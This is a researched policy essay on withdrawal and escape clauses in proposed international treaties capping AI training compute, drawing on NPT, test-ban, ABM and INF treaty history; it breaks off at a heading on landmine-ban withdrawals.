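# Escape clauses in AI agreements: how members could respond when non-members advance

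## What would an escape clause in an AI agreement do?

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would bind only its members, the states that join it. Suppose that the United States, China and the NATO countries agree to cap the amount of computing that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model. A few years later, a non-member buys tens of thousands of AI chips and starts constructing a building to house them. Once the building opens, that state can train a model that no member may lawfully match. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) analyzes a very similar case. An escape clause governs what members may do next. The term covers any treaty provision that lets members lawfully stop applying some or all of the limits.

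### What the agreement would limit

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train the model. A compute cap forbids runs above a set total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap.

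Governments can count chips, though they cannot directly observe the computations run on them. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. Sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about four years. Scher and colleagues would let no one keep more than sixteen together outside a monitored facility. Counting is feasible because, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power.

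No binding international cap of this kind exists as of December 2026. Finke describes efforts towards one as still in very early stages. In September, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) were still arguing for urgent legal work on AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. Every AI escape clause is therefore a proposal, and evidence about how such clauses work has to come from treaties on other subjects.

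### How a non-member could catch up

A non-member can advance in four ways: building its own data centres, finding better algorithms, training on a stronger model's outputs, and stealing a finished model. These differ a good deal in cost, but the design of an escape clause depends on how much warning each one gives members.

Data centre construction gives the most warning. Large data centres need massive chillers to keep the chips from overheating, and these are hard to hide from satellites, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The sites that Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to get from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). But a member worried about a determined rival will care more about the fastest builds than these typical ones.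 Finke, using Epoch's data, puts the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months and the fastest completed build of any frontier facility at around four months.

Seeing a building is also easier than knowing what is inside it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia by identifying the cooling units on its roofs, calculating how much heat they could remove, and inferring how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. The central estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the central estimate, and at the working speed assumed above, the campus could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. Members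 would probably know that a non-member had built such a campus, but they might misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two. Epoch AI gives a similar margin of error for its cooling model in general. For American sites, Epoch can also use building permits and company statements, which a secretive non-member would be unlikely to publish.

A non-member could also advance through better algorithms, without building new data centers. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett collects estimates of the yearly saving that range from threefold to sixtyfold, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. A non-member limited to training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a hundredfold saving to match a model that took 10²⁶. That would take 13 months at sixtyfold a year, a little over four years at threefold, and more than six and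 a half years at twofold. These estimates are too far apart for negotiators to set a sensible deadline.

The slow end may be nearer the truth for a small state. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains as training runs grow. If that pattern holds, a state with few chips would get much less out of a published idea than the averages suggest. But the members would have little to monitor. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so recruiting several of them might expose a secret programme. Otherwise, the first sign would be the finished model. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason,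 but the restriction would bind only the members' own scientists.

A non-member can also advance through distillation, in which its developers send someone else's stronger model large numbers of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This works well for getting close to the stronger model but is a poor way to surpass it. Any warning would appear in the records of the company that sells access to the stronger model, as an unusual volume of queries from accounts that may not reveal who controls them. A government learns of it only if the company looks, recognises the pattern and reports it. Members could make distillation harder by restricting who may use their best models, at some commercial cost.

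Theft may give no warning. A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes a single cluster of a few processors. A thief therefore doesn't need nearly all of the hardware that makes the construction route visible, and can continue training the stolen model with whatever chips it has. The victim may not notice the theft, and even a member that did would struggle to prove it to the others, so an escape clause that depends on proof would be of little use to it.

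### How far behind the followers are

Several groups now measure the gap in time by finding when a leading developer first reached the score of a following developer's best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months in October. As Raschka notes, laboratories may hold better models than they release, so all of these figures could understate the gap.

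Comparisons between countries are less settled. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the two countries' top models has almost completely closed. Both can be right, since a few points on a test may represent several months of work. Stanford HAI also reports growing doubts about how reliable the tests are.

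These numbers are not quite the right ones for an escape clause, which concerns non-members, because they mostly compare China with the United States, and both are members in the opening example. Scher and colleagues offer a rough guess that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, but that the next closest developer would likely need a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere. The distribution of hardware fits that guess. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everybody else.

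Open weights, however, make it easier for non-members to advance. Any state with a modest cluster can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today and start three months behind the public frontier, without a laboratory of its own. A cap on new training would not remove weights that are already public. Once members stop at a cap, a follower seven months behind would catch up in about seven months if it kept up its pace. It may slow down if part of that pace came from copying the leader.

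### Three kinds of clause

The most familiar escape clause is a right to withdraw on notice. A member announces that it is leaving and remains bound until the notice period ends. Arms-control treaties usually add a supreme-interests clause, which requires the departing state to decide for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke proposes a four-month notice period for an AI agreement so that members can stay ahead of a non-member that has just started to build, but four months is a long time if the non-member has stolen model weights.

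An entry-into-force condition applies at the start of a treaty and sets the number or list of states that must ratify before it binds anyone. This lets a cautious government sign early without limiting itself while its main rivals stay out. The condition works well for rivals that everyone can name in advance, but it offers no protection against a state that nobody thought to list, and any listed state can keep the treaty from taking effect for all the others.

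Under automatic suspension, the limits stop applying once a trigger occurs, with no further decision by any member. The trigger might be a non-member training a model above a set size. The naval treaties between the world wars had a similar provision, the escalator clause, which let a power exceed its limits in response to another's building. The drafters would have to decide what counts as catching up. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A non-member that used the same amount of compute would exceed Scher and colleagues' cap and still be far behind models that the members already run. Members must also be able to observe the trigger, which is possible for chips but mostly not for algorithms.

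### If the treaty says nothing

Negotiators could omit any provision for exit in the hope of making the commitment firmer. General treaty law would then govern exit. The default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law.

Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. Without exit terms, a member alarmed by a non-member would need the consent of every other member, including any that would rather see it held back. Article 56 covers such treaties. It rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then it requires twelve months' notice, which is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models. Intention would be hard to prove, because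 every arms-control treaty in Finke's survey spells out how a member may leave, so an omission looks deliberate. Article 60 lets members suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, but this doesn't help against a non-member, which has no obligations under the treaty to breach.

That leaves Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. A state may invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the effect is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". Courts read this narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube. Hungary cited political upheaval, the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge. The Court found that advances in environmental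 knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and that the changes together did not radically transform the obligations that remained.

Finke suggests that a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be a likely case for Article 62. The essential-basis condition is the easiest to meet, since few governments would accept a cap if they expected an outsider to exceed it. The condition that the change was unforeseen is harder to meet. Analysts report the gap between leaders and followers every few weeks, and Finke's own paper assumes capable non-members from the start and recommends a withdrawal clause because of them. A government that signed after such papers were published would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen the change. Its argument might be stronger if the change had a cause nobody had considered, such as an algorithmic breakthrough in a state with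 few chips. Stating in the preamble that the treaty depends on the members' lead would help a government show that the lead was an essential basis of its consent, but it would also make it harder to argue that losing the lead was unforeseen, because it would show that the parties had considered that possibility.

Article 62's wording on obligations would probably defeat a member's argument for leaving. The member's duty is to train nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP, and that duty stays the same after a non-member catches up, even though complying becomes more dangerous. The argument would be stronger if the agreement also obliged members to hold back outsiders, as Scher and colleagues propose through sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of outsiders' projects, because that burden grows with the outsider's strength. Under a plain compute cap, a member that relied on Article 62 would most likely breach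 the treaty by leaving.

A government that wants a lawful way out therefore has to get it in writing, and the others have to decide whether to grant it. Some favour granting it because an exit right reassures states that would otherwise stay away. Finke argues that judgements about the risks and benefits of AI change faster than in most fields, so states will prefer agreements with a plausible way out and may violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. The opposing view is that an exit right makes the limits fragile. If any member may leave when a non-member advances, every member has to plan for another's departure, and the prudent plan is to keep chips and research teams ready to resume. Finke finds this partly persuasive too, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no non-member had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The two views rest on different guesses about a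 government that hesitates to sign. The clause gains a member if that government would otherwise refuse, but only makes it easier to leave if it would have signed anyway.

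## Was the NPT's withdrawal clause written with non-members in mind?

American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the wording of the supreme-interests clause in Moscow in July 1963, for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The clause began as a way for the United States to resume nuclear testing if China, which nobody expected to join the treaty, started to test. The drafters of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reused it with two additions, and some AI treaty drafts now copy it. The clause never mentions non-members, because the 1963 negotiators deliberately left them out.

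### How China dropped out of the text

An earlier draft treaty stated the grounds for withdrawal explicitly. The United States and Britain presented this partial test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1962, and the American delegate, Arthur Dean, explained the withdrawal terms the next day. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), a member could leave if another member had violated the treaty, if a state outside it had tested a nuclear weapon, or if a test had occurred and nobody could establish who was responsible. Dean said that a non-member's test would justify withdrawal only if the departing state believed the test had jeopardised its security.

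The draft also made withdrawal slow. A member first had to request a conference and, if one met, explain its reasons there. It could give notice only after the conference ended or sixty days after its request, whichever came first. A ground for withdrawal like the one for unattributed tests would suit an AI agreement, because members might find a powerful model in circulation and be unable to tell who trained it.

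When the three powers met in Moscow the following July, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, opposed any withdrawal clause because he thought it would look bad to the public. But each side was worried about a particular non-member. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman reported telling Gromyko that Washington would feel differently about the clause if Moscow could promise that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. Gromyko could promise nothing about China, and he said that if France, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out and kept testing, the Soviet government would have to examine the situation. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But as a lawyer, he thought that if both sides had such cases in mind, they should write them down, and he warned that without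 a clause a member could leave suddenly.

Harriman also had to think of the Senate, where the treaty needed a two-thirds majority. When Gromyko asked whether senators might object to a treaty without a withdrawal clause, Harriman called that an understatement and said approval might be impossible, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. He offered to drop an article allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes if Gromyko would accept the clause.

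That day he also handed over a softer version, which Harriman and Fisher sent home in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. It let a member reconsider its position if another member failed to observe the treaty, or if "any other state" did what the members had promised not to do. The member would have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice would count only if it came between 60 and 120 days after the event, so a government could not leave immediately or use an old explosion as grounds for leaving.

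Gromyko answered on 18 July with a Soviet text that gave "extraordinary circumstances" as the only ground for withdrawal. The State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* records his view that it helped to leave out any reference to "violators". The next day Harriman asked to replace the phrase with a statement that a nuclear explosion had occurred in one of the prohibited environments. Gromyko objected that this accused a state, even without naming it. Harriman replied that anyone outside the three powers could set off such an explosion. Hailsham then asked whether the Soviets would reject any mention of a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation, and Gromyko said "Yes, indeed!" He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without naming them, and said they would all understand what it referred to. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*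 is the best evidence that the vague phrase had an agreed meaning that included tests by outsiders.

Washington disliked the Soviet wording for a different reason. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State Rusk called it a "totally illusory arrangement" that any member could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason, and predicted that the Senate would reject it. He suggested Harriman explain that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, but has the right to do so only if another member violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal.

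On 20 July, Gromyko proposed the compromise, which required the circumstances to be "related to the contents of the treaty" (State Department, *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*). Two days later, Harriman settled the remaining differences by changing only the English text, which would say "subject matter" instead of "contents" and "events" instead of "circumstances" (State Department, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) attribute Gromyko's insistence to his wish to avoid any hint to China that the negotiators were considering its future actions.

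The episode supports both sides of the argument about escape clauses. Harriman had an obvious reason to exaggerate the Senate's demands while bargaining, but Rusk's private message shows that Washington took them seriously. The American government believed that it could not join without a way out, but also that too easy a way out would make the treaty fail. The compromise satisfied the government but dropped the conference, the time limit on old events, and the separate grounds for withdrawing over a non-member's test or an unattributed one. No member left when China tested above ground in 1964.

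### What the NPT added

The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from ever acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the negotiations in Geneva, kept the entire 1963 clause in Article X.1. They added duties to notify the United Nations Security Council and to give reasons.

The old wording leaves the decision to the departing state, which has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if "it decides" that the events have occurred. The Soviets still thought a detailed clause unnecessary, because states could always leave. They also worried that an exit article might imply that states had no such right outside it. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, read the result as a compromise that starts from a state's sovereign right to leave and attaches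 conditions to it.

The negotiators never defined "extraordinary events". American officials spoke mainly of violations by other members, and Rusk also mentioned war and the dissolution of NATO. West Germany and Italy cared about NATO in particular, since they would be giving up nuclear weapons while relying on an alliance that might not last. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if members violated the treaty or failed to apply it, or if a third state supplied nuclear weapons to another.

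Some lawyers have suggested that an event is extraordinary only if the members could not foresee it or thought it very unlikely. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, rejects this because the negotiators openly discussed violations by other members as a ground for leaving, and anyone could foresee such violations. If Evans is right, a member of an AI agreement with the same clause could withdraw even if it had expected a non-member to catch up. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention would probably not allow withdrawal in that case.

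The events must also relate to the treaty's subject matter. For the 1963 test ban treaty, that meant nuclear explosions. The limits of the NPT's subject are less clear. Evans argues that nearly any threat to a state's security might qualify, since the treaty's purposes overlap with preventing war. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, confine the subject to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If an agreement capping compute used the same clause, a non-member's new data centre would qualify under either reading, but its troop movements would qualify only under Evans's.

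The notice period stayed at three months, apparently without serious objection. The requirement to notify the Security Council was more contentious. Under the 1963 treaty, a departing member had to notify only the other members (American Presidency Project, 1963). Brazil argued that the Council existed to keep the peace and should not be involved in the mechanics of leaving treaties. It also objected that some states on the Council would not belong to the NPT and should have no part in decisions about it. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss any situation that could affect international peace. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) adds that three months would give the Council's members time to consult, gather information and negotiate a response.

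Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons because it thought the content was a matter for the departing government alone, but the superpowers kept it. The statement is useful because other governments can dispute a specific claim more easily than a bare announcement. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, called the additions a brake on hasty withdrawal that left the basic right intact.

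### Nigeria's attempt to name non-members

In 1967 Nigeria proposed that the clause cover non-members again. A state could leave if the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or if other states' failure to join threatened its security by jeopardising the existing or potential balance of power in its area. The proposal also kept the general language about extraordinary events as a third ground. The ground concerning non-members would have helped a government that gave up nuclear weapons and then found that a neighbour had not.

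Canada objected, mainly because it feared delays in ratification. As Nielsen and Simpson summarise the argument, governments would hold back if they thought others might not join. Canada may have been right that naming absent neighbours would encourage everyone to wait for them. But a state that can leave if a neighbour stays out also has less reason to wait, because joining first is less risky. Neither government seems to have had evidence about how states would behave.

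Nigeria proposed new, vaguer wording in 1968 that would have let a state withdraw over "important international developments" likely to jeopardise its national interests. Brazil wanted to allow withdrawal over circumstances that had not yet arisen. Bunn and Timerbaev report that Brazil found little support, and the American-Soviet text remained unchanged.

A member can still cite a non-member under the general phrase "extraordinary events", because each member judges the events for itself. A nuclear test or the discovery of a secret programme counts as an event. It is harder to apply the word to a neighbour's continued absence if that neighbour refused to sign at the start and has done nothing since, even if its absence makes the treaty more dangerous to keep. Under an AI agreement, a non-member's slow accumulation of chips would raise the same difficulty.

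### North Korea leaves, twice

According to Nielsen and Simpson, the drafters had in mind states that withdrew because another member broke the rules or a non-member did something threatening. The drafters gave little thought to a state withdrawing for neither reason, as North Korea did after inspectors caught it breaking the rules itself.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The inspectors concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had declared. When they asked to see other sites nearby, North Korea refused. The IAEA's board backed the inspectors, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. It cited Team Spirit, a military exercise by American and South Korean forces, and said the inspectors were not impartial.

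The Security Council did little in the three months the drafters had allowed for a response. China would not agree to stronger action, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea refused again. The United States offered to negotiate. On the 89th day, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended its notice. Further talks led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, a deal that restrained North Korea's plutonium production.

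Despite the deal, the dispute resumed in 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it reasoned that 89 days of the notice period had passed in 1993 and only one remained. This time it also complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was preparing to attack it.

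The Security Council took no action against North Korea's withdrawal. Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China worked to prevent any action until North Korea's first nuclear test three years later. Ford also describes how the other members avoided deciding whether North Korea had left. At their conferences, the chair kept North Korea's name plate behind the desk, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a member and discarding it would have conceded that the withdrawal was valid.

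### Who judges the reasons

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that North Korea never satisfied Article X. The military exercise was not extraordinary, since American and South Korean forces had held many like it. It also did not involve nuclear weapons, which the United States had removed from South Korea in 1991. North Korea's 2003 complaints about President Bush might have been more serious, but they did not appear in the 1993 notice. North Korea could not use that notice to skip 89 days of the notice period and then rely on new reasons. The shortened notice matters less, because well over three months had passed by the time they wrote.

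The argument that even real bias among the inspectors would not have related to the treaty's subject matter is less convincing, because inspections are how members find out whether anyone is making a bomb. The timing counts more heavily against North Korea, which announced its withdrawal only after the inspectors had found a discrepancy and the board had supported them.

At the 2005 conference to review the NPT, the United States described withdrawal as "a sovereign right", a position closer to North Korea's interests than to those of the US's own former negotiator. Evans reaches a similar conclusion from the treaty's text. The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state, and the treaty creates no body to review it. The only legal limit Evans accepts is good faith, which requires the state to sincerely believe its reasons and not use them as a pretext. North Korea's withdrawal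 might still fail that test, but some state or institution would have to make that judgement.

The drafting history supports Evans on one point. In 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a conference at which a departing state would explain itself, so the negotiators knew how to provide for a hearing and chose not to. Bunn and Timerbaev can answer that the NPT's drafters restored some outside scrutiny by requiring a withdrawing state to give the Security Council notice and reasons. Nielsen and Simpson take a middle position, that the Council may review and criticise the reasons but may not veto the withdrawal.

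Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the UN Security Council can delay or stop a withdrawal, impose sanctions, or make the departing state give up nuclear material that it obtained as a member. But this authority comes from the UN Charter and depends on a threat to international peace, so the Council's decision need not depend on whether the state had good reasons to leave. Any action also needs nine votes, with none of the five permanent members opposed. If an AI agreement required members to send withdrawal notices to the Council, the United States or China could leave and then veto any measure against itself, because both are permanent members.

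Iran's threats show how a member can use the right to withdraw as leverage without exercising it. After the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iranian officials repeatedly said Iran might leave the NPT. In January 2020, weeks after an American strike killed the military commander Qassem Soleimani, Iran threatened to leave if the deal's remaining participants referred it to the Security Council. Evans considers Iran's grounds arguably easier to defend than the grounds other states had given for leaving arms-control treaties. Ford describes Iran's demands as extortion. These judgements are compatible, since a state can have a respectable legal case and still use it mainly to bargain.

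### Proposals to make leaving costly

After North Korea's exit, several governments tried to limit what a departing state could gain. Germany proposed in 2004 that a state accused of violating the NPT should be unable to withdraw. France proposed that a state that left should lose the use of nuclear materials, equipment and technology it had acquired as a member. In 2005 the European Union suggested keeping such items under inspection and restricting them to peaceful purposes. That year's review conference ended without agreement on any of these proposals. The Security Council took up part of the idea in Resolution 1887 of 2009, but it only encouraged suppliers to secure a right to take the items back and urged them to require permanent inspections.

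In 2020 Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspection work when North Korea left, again proposed a response to withdrawal. As Ford recounts it, Goldschmidt accepted that nobody could abolish the right to withdraw but wanted the Council to settle the consequences before another state did so. A binding resolution would declare any notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace, opening the way to sanctions or other measures. It would also keep a departing state's sensitive facilities under irreversible inspection and forbid their use for weapons. A narrower version would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its inspection agreement.

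Governments may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whose ally will break it. Ford doubts that they would agree even then. In Ford's account, Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned states see the NPT as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons and resist anything that would bind them more tightly.

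Ford would therefore start with a coalition of willing governments. They would commit in advance to act against any withdrawal that endangered peace, and pass laws imposing sanctions on a state that left after a violation. American alliances would agree beforehand to treat withdrawal by a violator or a hostile state as a threat to their collective security. The coalition would also press for stronger inspections that continued after exit, and would write supply contracts that required the return of nuclear goods. None of this requires a Security Council vote. For an AI agreement, the same approach would mean making departing members return the chips they had bought because of their membership, or keep them under monitoring.

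Ford would not penalise every withdrawal. A US ally that had lost American protection and faced invasion by a nuclear power might truthfully say that its supreme interests were in danger, and Ford thinks it would be wrong to deny that state the exit it was promised. A member of an AI agreement might make a similar argument if a hostile non-member were about to overtake it. Goldschmidt's narrower rule would not apply to that member unless inspectors had already found it in violation, while the broader rule would treat it as a threat to peace from the day it gave notice.

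## Have states left treaties because of what non-members did?

States have left treaties because of what non-members did, but none left in the case for which American negotiators wanted the supreme-interests clause. When China tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere in 1964, every member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty stayed. The clearest departures came sixty years later, when five neighbours of Russia left the convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which Russia has never joined. In between, the United States left two missile treaties. Non-members' missiles were the main stated reason for leaving one and an unofficial reason for leaving the other.

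### Staying in after outsiders tested

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, a year after the test ban took effect. President Johnson said that day that the United States had expected the test and had already allowed for it in its defence plans. He also warned against overestimating its military significance, because it takes many years to get from a crude device to a stockpile of reliable weapons. Two days later he said on television that the United States would keep supporting the test ban, and he called on China to join it. He also promised American support to any state without nuclear weapons that faced nuclear blackmail.

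Johnson could stay calm because the United States was hundreds of tests ahead and the treaty still let it test underground. To win the Senate's approval in 1963, Kennedy had promised to run a vigorous underground programme and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The United States kept up the kind of preparations that critics of escape clauses expect members to maintain in case somebody leaves, but it remained in the treaty.

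China went on to conduct more than twenty atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. France, the non-member that had worried Gromyko in Moscow, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and the Soviet Union didn't leave the treaty either. Australia and New Zealand, both members, sued France over its tests at the International Court of Justice in 1973. The Court ended the cases the next year because France had announced it would stop.

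India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and had more to fear from China's bomb than most members of the test ban did. It stayed in the treaty, developed its own nuclear explosive and tested it underground in May 1974, which the treaty allowed. The NPT would have forbidden this, but India had refused to join.

India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan, also outside the NPT, followed on 28 and 30 May. No NPT member gave notice of withdrawal after these tests or India's 1974 test, and some states joined soon afterwards. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Brazil, which had objected to parts of the withdrawal clause in the 1960s, joined four months after Pakistan's tests. Members did try to make it harder for non-members to develop nuclear weapons. After 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export controls. In June 1998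 the Security Council condemned the new tests, urged both countries to join the NPT, and declared that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under it.

The fact that members stayed in the treaty is weaker evidence than it looks. Pakistan had the most to fear from India's bomb, but it had declined to join the NPT while India stayed out. China, India's other rival, was a member by 1998 but was allowed to keep its nuclear weapons. Most other members were far away or had a nuclear-armed ally. Japan and South Korea faced a harder choice when North Korea, by then outside the NPT, tested a bomb in 2006. They stayed in the treaty and relied on American protection.

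### Missiles from third states and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so neither side needed to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences. The treaty was based on the assumption that the only missiles worth worrying about belonged to the two parties. That assumption looked weaker after North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998.

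President Bush announced the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002. According to the diplomatic note that Evans quotes, a number of "state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and several states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. The note also said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative.

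Lawyers disagreed about whether these reasons satisfied the supreme-interests clause. One objection was that the spread of missiles fell outside the subject of a treaty on missile defences. Evans sensibly rejects this, because a limit on defences matters only if somebody has missiles. The reference to the Soviet collapse is harder to defend, since the United States had known about it for ten years and stayed in the treaty. Evans also finds the note vague because it did not describe any particular event as extraordinary. But no government challenged the American right to leave.

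Iran and North Korea were developing missiles that the ABM Treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against. They had not built missile defenses, which were what the treaty limited. A similar problem could arise under a compute cap if a non-member trained a model far below the cap that was unusually good at cyberattacks, and a member believed that only a model above the cap could defend against it. An escape clause triggered by the size of the non-member's training run would not let the member exceed the cap in this case.

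Russia's response was mild at first. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002, during the American notice period, the two presidents signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. On 14 June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had tied its approval of START II to the survival of the ABM Treaty. Evans considers the declaration largely symbolic, because START II had never entered into force.

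Russia's later response was less friendly. In March 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for them. By then the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which could not have stopped a large Russian attack. Russia might have built some of the weapons anyway, so it is uncertain how much the withdrawal contributed.

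### The INF Treaty and China's missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China, which was never a party, built a large force of them. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

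The United States officially left the INF Treaty because of Russia's conduct. On 2 February 2019 Secretary of State Pompeo gave six months' notice, citing Russia's "continued non-compliance" in developing and deploying a forbidden missile, the 9M729. Russia denied any violation. President Trump had also mentioned China when he announced the plan in October 2018, telling reporters it was unacceptable for the United States to observe the agreement while Russia and China built such missiles. Evans notes that Washington and Moscow had both complained that the treaty left China's arsenal unconstrained, and had suggested a new agreement that would include China.

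Russia's violation was also more useful legally to the United States than China's build-up, because only a member can commit a breach that justifies suspending the treaty. The six-month notice period did not restrain either side, since the United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice and Russia suspended its own in reply.

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019. Defence Secretary Mark Esper said the next day that he wanted to put new intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range of more than 500 kilometres. Russia saw the speed of the test as proof of bad faith, and China accused the United States of leaving in search of a military advantage. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles of this class to the Philippines. In August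 2025 Russia abandoned the promise it had made after the US exit not to deploy such missiles first.

China's missiles clearly mattered, but the United States had tolerated their growth for about two decades. It could put similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover, and it got something in return for its restraint as long as Russia complied. Russia's violation removed that benefit. Nobody can tell whether China's build-up alone would eventually have been enough to make the United States withdraw. Still, the order of events suggests that a government will tolerate a non-member's advance for longer if the other members comply.

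### Five neighbours of Russia leave the landmine ban

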